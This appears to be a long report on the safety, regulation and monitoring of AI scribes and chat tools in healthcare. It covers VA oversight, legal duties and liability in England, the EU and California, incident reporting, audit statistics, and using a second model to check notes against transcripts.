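| Review current use, define permitted clinical uses and set out who oversees them and how to reduce risks | Agreed in principle | Write guidance on clinical use, with technical controls, testing, monitoring and penalties for misuse |
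| Evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should be adapted for chat tools | Agreed | Write guidance to ensure testing, impact assessment, monitoring and training for clinical use |
| Include AI risks in patient safety programmes and train staff to report them | Agreed | Update reporting systems and develop training materials |

Bartrum did not explain why he agreed with the first recommendation only in principle. His plan covers future guidance in some detail but does not mention reviewing how staff use the tools now. Without that review, VA may write rules for uses its leaders imagine and miss common ones. Errors that chat tools have already put into records would also stay there.

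He went further on safeguards than the inspectors, who had recommended only an evaluation. He did not say whether VA would classify clinical use of the tools as high-impact. If it did, VA would have to stop that use until it had the safeguards or waivers in place, because the OMB deadline has passed. VA therefore has a reason to add the safeguards first and change the classification later, if at all.

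After the January memorandum, VA's AI leaders gave the patient safety centre a place on the VHA subcommittee that assesses AI. The centre plans to work with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the next update of the incident reporting system. It also intends to help write a standard definition of an AI patient safety error and to run a campaign teaching staff to recognise and report such errors.

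The centre also wants investigators to consider AI during root cause analysis, in which a team works back from an incident to find out why it happened. This could help in Mr Hale's case even if nobody suspected AI at first, because an investigator who routinely asked about chat tools might prompt the doctor to remember VA GPT, or at least to look for her prompt. But teams can analyse only a small share of 180,000 reports a year in this much detail, so recognising AI's role in most errors would still depend on what the person filing the report knew.

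A new category lets staff record AI as a cause, but it has the same limit. The manager who investigated Mr Hale's fall would not choose it without some sign that AI had drafted the note. Bartrum promised "transparency mechanisms" without defining them. They might include a provenance tag, which would give the manager that sign, but he did not commit to one.

The penalties for misuse could discourage staff from reporting errors, because a doctor who had used VA GPT in a way the guidance forbids would have a reason not to mention it if something went wrong. The Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advise health organisations to allow voluntary, blinded reports of AI safety events, and the inspectors cite this advice. VA could keep its penalties for reckless use and still protect staff who report their own mistakes.

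### Developments since June 2026

VA has lost some of the people responsible for these plans. Bartrum left on 6 July, after less than seven months in the job. Military Times reported that his deputy, Lee Payne, would stand in for him, but within days an internal email named John Figueroa as acting head of VHA, according to FedScoop's *VA taps familiar face as acting health secretary overseeing EHR work*. Figueroa had already held the job from November 2025 to January 2026, when much of the review took place. VA's chief technology and AI officer had announced his departure in March, Bureaucracy Times reports.

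His email listed the AI scribe among the technologies that VHA would continue to adopt. In September, Robles (2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that VA was seeking a department-wide contract for scribes in 2026. This may improve safety if clinicians draft visit notes with the scribe, which VA has to test and monitor, instead of with chat tools. The scribe will not replace chat tools for summarising long records. It will also increase the number of AI-drafted notes, and the inspectors found that VA could not identify such notes afterwards.

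In November 2026, Bureaucracy Times still gave April 2027 as the target for all three recommendations. There is no known announcement that the AI category is in use. If the category isn't available until the deadline, staff will have filed about 150,000 safety reports since the inspectors published their findings without an option to record AI as the cause.

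## Legal duties to review AI output and report incidents

In England, the European Union (EU) and the United States, the duty to check AI text or report its errors often depends on how the tool is classified, and many documentation tools fall outside the strictest rules. For example, officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs avoided most of a federal rule on AI, OMB memorandum M-25-21, because they did not classify their chat tools as high-impact.

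An invented case helps compare the three. Daniel Osei sees his doctor about severe itching, and the doctor prescribes hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The AI scribe's note and its letter to a skin specialist both list hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure. The doctor signs them without noticing. The pharmacy still dispenses the right drug because the doctor issued the prescription separately. A week later, Mr Osei reads his copy of the letter, compares it with the box his medicine came in, and phones the practice. One of the real errors The Next Web described was very similar.

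### Who has to check the output

A doctor's duty in England to read an AI-drafted note before signing it comes from guidance, professional standards and the law of negligence; no Act of Parliament specifically requires it. In their July 2026 letter to health service leaders, NHS England and the MHRA confirmed that users are responsible for checking an AI scribe's output. They also asked boards to make sure staff know the tool's limitations and someone is clearly accountable for decisions based on its output. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises clinicians to always check an AI result before making a clinical decision, as they would with any test.

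A court deciding whether Mr Osei's doctor was negligent would probably consider this guidance. Inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services in England, may also look at how safely an organisation has introduced a tool and whether staff had training. But nobody has defined how thorough a check has to be, so a doctor who glances at a note and one who compares it with the prescription can both say they reviewed it.

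The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which supplies a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The support requirement could help overworked staff, because a hospital that gave nurses ten seconds to check each rating from a triage tool would find it hard to argue that it had supported them.

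California's Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030), in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice goes at the start of a letter or email and stays visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters are exempt.

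A clinic can also leave out the notice if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. A review by an administrator does not count.

This exemption gives clinics a good reason to have clinicians read the drafts, and it keeps notices rare enough that patients may still pay attention to them. However, AB 3030 does not define a review or require evidence of one. A clinic could have sent every faulty reply from the planted-error experiment without a notice, leaving patients with less reason to double-check the replies.

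AB 3030 would not apply to the note in Mr Osei's record, because the note is not a message to a patient. His copy of the letter might count as one, but it would not need a notice because his doctor had reviewed it, though poorly.

The Trump administration has issued executive orders against some state AI laws. According to *AI Governance in Health Care*, a guide by the law firm Baker Donelson, state consumer-protection and licensing laws remain in place. California's AB 3030 is probably one of these laws, because the state enforces it through its medical boards and its licensing of health facilities.

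### Who has to keep a hazard log

England's main safety standards for health software apply whether or not the software is a medical device. NHS England publishes two of them under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 covers suppliers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy the software, such as hospital trusts and GP practices.

Both standards require a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician with training in risk management. The officer oversees the hazard log and approves a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that the system is safe enough to use. A supplier's safety case covers the product in general, while a practice's covers its own circumstances, such as whether the scribe writes directly into the record. An entry for Mr Osei's error might look like this:

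| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A letter names the wrong drug |
| Cause | The scribe confuses two similar names |
| Possible harm | Another doctor continues, stops or changes treatment because of the letter |
| Supplier's control | The software flags any drug that does not match the prescription |
| Practice's controls | The doctor checks drug names before signing, and the practice audits a sample of letters |
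| Risk | A score for severity and likelihood, before and after the controls |

The score depends heavily on how well the doctor's check works. Suppose the scribe names the wrong drug in one letter in 200, and a practice sends 200 letters a week. If doctors catch 95% of these errors, one wrong letter goes out about every 20 weeks. If they catch a third, as in the planted-error experiment, about two wrong letters go out every three weeks. A safety officer who assumes 95% could rate the hazard as acceptable when it is not, so the log should state where its estimate comes from.

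The log should also be updated when something goes wrong. Both standards require organisations to review safety concerns that arise after the software goes live. The practice should reconsider this entry after Mr Osei's phone call, even though nobody came to harm.

Evidence on how well suppliers and health services comply is limited. Grimes and Oskrochi, in *The NHS’s digital blind spot*, wrote that a letter from NHS England about AI scribes had revealed that many clinicians were unaware of their legal obligations. They describe suppliers that treat safety documents as an afterthought, and GP practices that have to assess complex software without expert help. They also point out that much simpler software has caused large failures. Errors in how one GP system fed diagnosis codes into a heart disease risk calculator affected up to 270,000 people. They give no figures on compliance, and both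 work for a company that sells compliance services. Their account of small practices is still believable, since few have a clinician with time to write a safety case.

Buyers also struggle to check what suppliers claim. The preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports on a search that found 118 AI scribes available to UK clinicians in November 2025. Nine claimed to be Class I medical devices, and the researchers could confirm six of those on the MHRA's register. Eighty-eight products had a data protection statement, but suppliers rarely published evidence to support it. The search took place before NHS England launched its registry of self-certified suppliers. It did not measure compliance with DCB0129, but it suggests that a doctor would have had trouble finding out which products complied.

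In the EU, comparable duties apply only to high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, and a public hospital that deploys an emergency triage system must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. In the United States, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies, issued voluntary guidance in September 2025 that recommends assessing risk and bias. An ordinary AI scribe would probably not need a hazard log in the EU or the United States, so England is stricter on this point.

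### When an AI scribe is a medical device

The MHRA's guidance, published on 29 July 2026, treats some AI scribes as medical devices and others not. The Next Web instead reported that the guidance came out in August and that the MHRA had not classified scribes as devices at all. Earlier NHS guidance required suppliers to have Class I medical device registration to join the national registry, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*.

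According to the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, as the manufacturer describes it in instructions, labels and advertising. Software intended for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease is a medical device. Software does not become one just because clinicians use it or it contains a language model. The table summarises the MHRA's nine examples.

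| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Arranges what was said into lists of problems or medicines for review | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary, including facts from the record, for review | No |
| Offers "insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
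| Only summarises, but the manufacturer claims it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Analyses a conversation and test results, then suggests diagnoses | Yes |
| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

An AI scribe can legally become a medical device if its manufacturer makes medical claims when advertising it. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not prevent this if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

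A mistake also does not turn a scribe into a medical device. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce known hazards such as hallucinations, but says that unintended output does not by itself give a product a new purpose. Mrs Pike's scribe produced a diagnosis her GP had never made, but it would still not be a medical device if its manufacturer intended it only to summarise the conversation.

A clinician reviews the output of every product on the non-device side of the table. The legal category depends on whether the manufacturer intends this review, not on how many errors clinicians catch. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

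The MHRA has a reasonable legal argument, since the UK's device regulations define a device by its medical purpose, not by how much harm a mistake could do. Class I registration gave patients less protection than it might seem, because manufacturers declare it themselves and only Class IIa and above require certification by an approved outside body. A scribe that provides "decisive information" for a diagnosis would normally be in Class IIa.

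Manufacturers of medical devices, even those in Class I, have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Patients lose this protection when a scribe is not a medical device, because its manufacturer has no such duty to the MHRA, though DCB0129 still applies.

The same reasoning probably covers tools that summarise documents. The discharge summary tool at Chelsea and Westminster closely resembles the MHRA's example of a product that drafts summaries from the record, although the guidance is about products that use speech. NHS England nevertheless classes its tool as a Class I device. Triage software is more likely to be a device because it infers how urgent a patient's symptoms are instead of repeating what someone said.

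### Which tools the EU treats as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". This clearly covers software that ranks patients in an emergency department. It is less clear whether it covers a tool that sorts requests to a GP practice, since most of those requests are not emergencies but the tool is meant to identify the ones that are.

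A tool can also be high-risk AI because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment under EU law. EU device rules put most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so software that could be Class I in Britain may need that assessment in the EU and therefore count as high-risk.

Many documentation tools probably fall outside both categories. Tools that only draft notes, summarise hospital stays or draft replies about appointments are not on the Annex III list and are unlikely to be medical devices. A tool that advises individual patients on treatment could be a device. Leaving out summary tools is somewhat odd, because a wrong diagnosis in a summary can affect a patient for longer than a wrong triage rating.

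The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Existing laws on devices and data protection still apply.

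### Who has to report an incident

In England, a member of staff normally enters the initial report in the local system that feeds Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). Staff can record near misses as well as harm. If the scribe is a medical device, NHS England also asks organisations to send the MHRA a Yellow Card report and encourages them to tell the manufacturer.

Medical device manufacturers have a firmer duty. By law, they must report serious incidents to the MHRA. A serious incident is an event that led, might have led or might lead to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. "Might have led" can include a mistake that a patient caught in time.

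The duty of candour requires healthcare providers in England to tell the patient and apologise when an incident causes harm above a set threshold. NHS Resolution asks organisations to notify it early of potential claims involving avoidable harm from AI, because it has seen few such claims so far.

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days, or within ten if someone may have died as a result. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority. An incident counts as serious on health grounds only if it leads to death or serious harm, so near misses do not qualify. A deployer must also alert the provider and the authority, and suspend use, if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health. Several near misses might give a hospital reason to think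 so. For AI that is itself a medical device, most incident reports fall under EU device law instead, which uses the same "might have led" wording as the British rules.

US law imposes no general duty to report errors in AI-written notes. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reports, which leave out details that identify the patient or the hospital. Hospitals can submit these reports through existing confidential channels, such as patient safety organisations, which collect reports from many hospitals under federal legal protection.

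Blinding removes the common fear that a report will end up in a lawsuit or a newspaper, which keeps people from reporting. It also makes reports harder to follow up, because ten similar reports could come from ten hospitals or from one hospital with a faulty microphone. A blinded report is much more useful if it keeps the product's name and version, which do not identify the patient.

Some American reporting duties apply to serious harm from any cause. For example, a California hospital must tell the state about a death or serious disability associated with a medication error. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but this requirement does not cover doctors' offices or software that is not a device.

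### The wrong drug name under each system

Mr Osei caught the error before it harmed him. The table shows who would have to act after his phone call.

| | England | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practice | Should record a near miss locally and in LFPSE | No duty under the AI Act | No duty, but can report voluntarily |
| Supplier of a scribe that is not a device | Has to assess the concern under DCB0129 if it learns of it | No duty under the AI Act | No duty |
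| Supplier of a scribe that is a device | Has to tell the MHRA if the error might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health | Has to tell the national device authority on the same test | Has to tell the FDA if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| The practice, if he asks for a correction | Normally has one month to respond | Normally has one month to respond | Normally has 60 days to act |

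In the most likely case, where the scribe only drafts notes and is not a medical device, no law in the table requires anyone to report an incident to a regulator. Some EU countries have their own rules on reporting medical errors, which could require a report. England comes closest to requiring one, but a busy receptionist could correct the letter and apologise without recording the near miss, and nobody would notice.

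The supplier might also never find out. DCB0129 requires the supplier to assess concerns it receives, and a device manufacturer can report only the incidents it knows about. If the practice does not tell the supplier, the scribe may go on confusing the same two drugs elsewhere.

The duty to correct a record on request is the most dependable one in all three systems. It comes from data protection law in England and the EU and from health privacy law in the United States. It protects Mr Osei well if the practice also sends a correction to the specialist. It does not protect other patients, because the practice can change "hydralazine" to "hydroxyzine" without recording that a scribe made the mistake.

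### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on future rules. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later. One recommendation is that new AI models start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as evidence from real use builds up. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's L-plates.

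The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI medical devices, stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and a way for the public to look up safety information on specific devices, including adverse incidents. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* also lists fines for manufacturers that break the law and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme among the proposals. Manufacturers would report on their devices' performance more regularly.

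These measures would do little about Mr Osei's scribe if it stayed outside the definition of a medical device. The Commission does recommend updating that definition to make clearer when regulators should treat software as a device. It also found that manufacturers self-declare many AI products as Class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of their risks, and that some of these products may need more oversight before use. A new definition could include scribes or confirm that they are excluded, depending on how the government writes it.

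The Commission proposes a toolkit to help health services judge whether they are ready to use a product, and a shared collection of good practice. It also wants contracts to state what the manufacturer and the health service must each do to control risks, so that frontline staff do not carry all the responsibility after a product goes live. Such contracts could help with scribes even if the definition of a device stays the same. For example, a contract could require the practice to report every wrong drug name to the supplier, and the supplier to warn its other customers.

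None of this is law, but the government and the MHRA have promised a formal response. The Health Foundation, a charity, did research for the Commission. Its chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

### Who is liable when an error causes harm

Mr Osei has no negligence claim because the wrong letter did not injure him. Suppose instead that the specialist relied on the letter and told him to keep taking hydralazine, and that he fainted and broke his hip. In England he would most likely claim against the practice or the hospital. NHS Resolution expects patients to bring far more claims against NHS organisations than against AI developers.

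A court would begin with the usual test for negligence. Under *Bolam* (1957), clinicians are not negligent if they acted in a way that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Under *Bolitho* (1997), the court can reject that opinion if it does not stand up to logical analysis. If skimming notes written by AI scribes became normal, doctors could argue that their colleagues do the same, but under *Bolitho* a court could still decide that signing a letter without checking the drug names is unreasonable. No English judgment has yet clarified the standard of care for AI tools.

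NHS doctors would rarely pay such a claim themselves. State indemnity schemes cover NHS care that involves AI, even when staff use AI in ways their employer has not approved, as long as they do so in the course of their work. NHS Resolution's *Clinical Negligence Scheme for General Practice frequently asked questions* confirms that the scheme for GPs also covers claims about triaging patients' requests, including online requests. State schemes do not pay to defend anyone against criminal charges of gross negligence.

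The Medical Protection Society (MPS), a membership organisation that defends doctors against claims, warned in June 2026 that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI errors. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026) gives two of the MPS's examples, a tool that misses a lung tumour on an X-ray and one that recommends too much warfarin, a blood thinner. In the MPS's *Closing the AI liability gap*, the warfarin case is a hypothetical in which the GP keeps clinical responsibility for the prescription, but the MPS argues that the developer should share the liability. Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* quotes a related concern that doctors could face claims for rejecting good AI advice as well as for following bad advice.

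The MPS blames a gap in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act lets people injured by a defective product claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. But courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act, according to Mondaq. Pulse reports that the MPS wants the government to class AI systems as products subject to this strict liability, along the lines of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive explicitly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. US federal and state legislators are considering proposals on product liability for AI, according to Baker Donelson.

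The UK's health department replied that it would review the MPS's recommendations. NHS Resolution was still drafting its guidance when the MPS issued the warning, but has since confirmed that its schemes cover AI. This largely addresses the concern that individual NHS doctors will have to pay compensation. However, the NHS bears the cost instead of the supplier, and a doctor can still face a stressful claim or an investigation by a professional regulator.

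The Commission recognised the risk of a liability sink, but MPS deputy medical director Sarah Townley said it was disappointing that it made no specific recommendations on product liability law. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* also includes comments from two suppliers, who were responding to the Commission, not the MPS. Accurx said that it reviews a random sample of its scribe's notes every month and that clinicians sign off every note before it enters the record. OneAdvanced welcomed the emphasis on monitoring and human oversight. Monthly sampling is a useful safeguard, but relying on sign-off leaves clinicians with final responsibility for catching errors, which is what worries the MPS.

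In one way, the MPS's argument is weaker for scribes than for its own examples. A doctor cannot easily spot a tumour that both they and the software have missed, but Mr Osei's doctor knew which drug he had prescribed and could have caught the error. Even so, a supplier that had to pay for some of the harm would have more reason to prevent errors for all its customers, for example by checking each drug name against the prescription. It might also charge more or set stricter rules for users.

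Health services can use contracts to shift some of the cost of claims to suppliers without waiting for a new law. NHS Resolution advises them to require suppliers to hold adequate indemnity cover and to agree how the NHS would recover money after a claim. NHS England warns that liability may otherwise default to the trust or practice, which cannot hand its duty of care to a software company.

Recovering the money would also require proof that the scribe made the mistake. NHS Resolution recommends keeping a record of which tools and versions were in use and how clinicians considered the output. If the practice had deleted the recording and the original draft, the supplier could argue that Mr Osei's doctor had said "hydralazine" or typed it while editing.

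## How errors add up across a health service, and how to track them

The wrong drug in Mr Osei's letter was one error at one practice. The number of errors that a whole health service files in a year depends on how much text its AI tools produce, how often a draft contains a serious error, and how often staff catch it:

errors that get through = number of outputs × share with a serious error × (1 − detection rate)

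Suppose a service produces one million AI-drafted notes a year and 3% of them, or 30,000, contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 30% of the faulty drafts, 21,000 get through, compared with 3,000 if they catch 90%. These inputs are invented, and changing them changes the result a lot.

| Drafts with a serious error | 30% caught | 60% caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
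| 3% | 21,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 70,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

The number of outputs is easy to find because it should be in the supplier's logs. The share with a serious error is much less certain. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians at the University of California, Davis, reviewed 356 drafts of their own notes and found that 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. With a sample that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, even if the physicians noticed every error. The detection rate is the least certain, because the best direct evidence is the planted-error experiment, which had only 20 physicians.

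The error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch can also affect each other. Suppose a supplier halves its error rate from 3% to 1.5%, but reviewers become less careful because they see fewer mistakes, and catch 20% of them instead of 60%. The service still files 12,000 faulty notes per million, the same as before the improvement.

Reviewers can also miss some kinds of error much more often than the average detection rate suggests. Suppose 20,000 of the 30,000 faulty drafts contain a wrong detail and the other 10,000 contain an omission. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong details and 20% of the omissions, they catch 60% of the errors overall, but 8,000 of the 12,000 they miss are omissions.

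The formula counts faulty notes, but many of the errors in them will harm no patients because nobody acts on them. Other errors will spread into further records through codes and copied text, and the formula doesn't count those copies.

### The same fault at every site

Doctors who write their own notes also make mistakes, but these tend to vary from doctor to doctor, while practices that use the same AI scribe are all exposed to the same faults. Suppose Mr Osei's scribe confuses hydroxyzine with hydralazine in one note in 5,000. A clinic that writes 100 notes a week would have about one such error a year, and none in roughly a third of years. A service that writes a million notes a year would have about 200.

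The clinic's staff would reasonably treat their one case as an isolated mistake. Someone who received reports from every clinic would see a pattern, even if staff reported only 5% of cases, because ten reports a year would involve the same two drugs.

Fox and colleagues found a fault like this when they tested three scribes. In 22 consultations, one product left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud. In one note, it recorded the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis itself. The fault appeared in both of the product's note templates, so it probably comes from how the product builds its notes. A GP who already knows the diagnosis could easily miss the omission.

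The supplier can fix a shared fault for everyone at once, but an update can also introduce a fault everywhere overnight. When Asgari and colleagues had their model list facts before writing, major hallucinations across 25 notes rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. They caught this in testing and dropped the change.

If a similar update doubled the serious error rate at the million-note service from 3% to 6%, reviewers who catch 30% of these errors would miss nearly 60 more a day. By the time of an audit six weeks later, they would have missed about 2,400 extra errors.

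The service might not know about the update. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* points out that local teams cannot reliably detect silent version changes, and proposes testing models repeatedly with a fixed panel of cases, as laboratories do with control samples. A health service could run the same 200 recorded test consultations through the product every week. Because the recordings stay the same, a jump in errors would almost certainly come from the product.

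Other guidance relies more on suppliers. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises health organisations to set up a way for vendors to tell them about updates that might require a new check. The UK's National Commission wants manufacturers of AI medical devices to have a way to report worsening performance, according to HTN. Both would help, but a supplier may not know that its update has made notes worse in a particular clinic.

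### From one phone call to a recall

Suppose Mr Osei's practice belongs to the million-note service. For his phone call to lead to a fix for every patient, the service would need several things in place.

1. The software adds a provenance tag to each letter with the scribe's name and version, so the receptionist who takes his call can see that AI drafted it.
2. The system keeps the original draft with the signed letter. The draft already contains "hydralazine", so the doctor did not type it.
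3. The receptionist files a near miss on a form that has an AI category and copies the product and version from the tag.
4. The letter includes a link for reporting mistakes. Mr Osei can use it himself in case the practice corrects his letter and reports nothing.
5. Each month, auditors compare a random sample of notes with the recordings, which also finds errors that nobody has reported.
6. Staff review test drafts with planted errors, so the service knows roughly how many wrong drug names get past them.
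7. A named person compares the reports and audit results with a threshold agreed in advance, and suspends the product or one of its features if they cross it.
8. Staff search for other letters from the same version that name hydralazine for patients who have never had a prescription for it. They correct these and tell everyone who received a copy.

The AI category matters because there are too many reports to read through in search of scribe errors. Staff in England recorded 855,535 events in the national reporting system between October and December 2025, or about 9,300 a day, according to NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had no such category, and its inspectors found no reports that mentioned AI. *AI and Patient Safety*, a page from the software supplier RLDatix, also calls for a separate AI category and describes poor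 links between patient record systems and incident reporting tools as a major barrier. Without a link, the receptionist has to copy the version number by hand and may leave it out.

*From model failure to system harm* proposes a longer list of fields for AI incident reports, including what the user did with the output, whether the problem has happened before and, where possible, how many outputs the tool has produced. The number of outputs is especially useful because it shows the rate of reports, which is 50 times higher for ten reports from 20,000 notes than for ten from a million.

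Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) reports that some American health systems are introducing ways to flag AI problems and report them to one central place. Raj Ratwani, who worked on the planted-error experiment, told the magazine's readers that the number of errors and potential safety issues with new AI tools is "staggering". In England, HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) says that patients need easy ways to raise concerns, and announces an investigation into the use of AI scribes in hospitals.

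The search in the last step works for Mr Osei because there is a word to search for. If the scribe had been leaving out allergies, staff would have to compare the notes with transcripts or recordings, or contact the patients.

### What an audit can rule out

An audit that finds no serious errors in 300 notes sounds reassuring. But if 1% of all notes contained a serious error, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be:

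0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The audit therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1%. In the million-note service, up to 10,000 faulty notes a year would still be consistent with an audit that found no errors. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of notes audited.

| Notes audited, no errors found | Highest likely error rate | Faulty notes per million |
|---|---|---|
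| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 200 |

The last row corresponds to the fault in Mr Osei's scribe. Auditors would need to check about 15,000 notes for a 95% chance of seeing it, so a service is much more likely to find it through pooled reports or by automatically comparing drug names with prescriptions.

These limits hold only if auditors catch every error. If they catch 80%, the limit for 300 clean notes rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The notes also have to come from many clinicians and sites.

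Small audits can find common problems. In *An evaluation framework*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested their own scribe on recordings of 40 real visits and found it weak on factual accuracy and on capturing new medicines. But a fault that appeared in none of the 40 notes could still affect up to 7% of notes.

Auditors should check an AI scribe's notes against the recording, not against a clinician's note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections against the transcripts. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. An audit that treated such notes as correct would attribute some of the clinicians' errors to the scribe.

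The threshold for suspending an AI scribe has to allow for chance. Suppose a service accepts serious errors in 1% of signed notes, audits 300 notes a month and suspends the scribe if it finds eight or more with serious errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the audit would trigger a suspension in about one month in 100. At 2% it would do so in about one month in four, and at 4% in about nine months in ten. A lower threshold would detect a rise to 2% sooner but cause more unnecessary suspensions.

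*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that monitoring have a clear owner and "stop rules". Agreeing on the rules beforehand matters because a manager whose clinics rely on a scribe will always have reasons to wait for another month's data. Some events, such as two clinics reporting the same drug mix-up, should trigger action without statistical evidence. Suspending the scribe also has risks, since clinicians go back to writing notes themselves and make their own mistakes. Returning to the previous version, or turning off only the letter-writing function, may be safer.

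### Measuring how many errors staff catch

If a service keeps both drafts and signed notes, its auditors can estimate the detection rate from real work. Suppose they find serious errors in 15 of 300 drafts, and clinicians corrected six of the 15 before signing. The estimated detection rate is 40%, but with only 15 errors the true figure could be from about 20% to 64%.

Planted errors give a more precise answer because the service decides how many there are. If staff catch 60 out of 100, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 69%. The test drafts should be about fictitious patients, and the software should prevent anyone from sending or filing them. Staff will probably try harder if they recognise a test, so the result is likely to be somewhat better than their everyday performance.

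Planting omissions in notes to test reviewers is hard because notes repeat the same facts in different places. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In many of the others, the fact was still somewhere in the note. A reviewer who doesn't flag a "missing" allergy may have seen it in another paragraph, so someone has to check the altered notes before using them to judge staff.

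Asking clinicians to report errors in their own notes leaves out the errors they miss, but it is easier. At UC Davis, the survey took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, and physicians usually did it on the day of the visit. The project team asked each physician to assess 20 notes, but the median was 11 despite regular reminders. These physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, so a service that depends on voluntary checks should expect fewer from physicians who didn't volunteer.

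### Checking notes with a second model

Having another language model compare each note with the transcript would cost much less than having people do it. To test this, Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except that one contained an error. They measured how often a checking model scored the faulty note lower than the correct one. A model that guessed would do so half the time.

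Across eight ways of setting up the checker, it flagged 79% to 94% of the notes with added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of those with omissions. Omissions are probably harder to catch because they leave nothing in the note to check, whereas an invented drug name can be looked for in the transcript. Rewording the instructions, combining several votes and having software optimise the prompt mostly changed how often the checker raised a flag, without making the flags more accurate.

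Checking the note against a list of facts from the transcript worked better. The researchers tried this in separate steps and in a single prompt. The table applies their results to 1,000 invented notes, 150 of which have an omission.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission, flagged | 37 | 55 |
| Notes with an omission, missed | 113 | 95 |
| Complete notes, wrongly flagged | 23 | 53 |

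The single prompt catches more omissions and costs about a tenth as much per note, but almost half of its flags are wrong. The separate steps identify the missing fact and how serious it is, so each flag is much quicker to deal with. Both methods miss most omissions, so a practice whose clinicians assumed unflagged notes were complete and stopped checking them would be worse off than one with no checker.

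Both also struggle when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere. For example, a penicillin allergy might appear in the patient's history but not in the allergy list. A checker may find it and pass the note, but a doctor prescribing in a hurry will look at the list.

The researchers had to reset the threshold for raising a flag on notes from real scribes, because the settings from their test notes did not work on them. A service would need to do the same for its own product, using notes that people have already checked. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* also finds that many aspects of a model's performance still need human review and a trusted reference for comparison.

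To catch a misheard drug name, the checker would also need to transcribe the recording again or look at the prescription.

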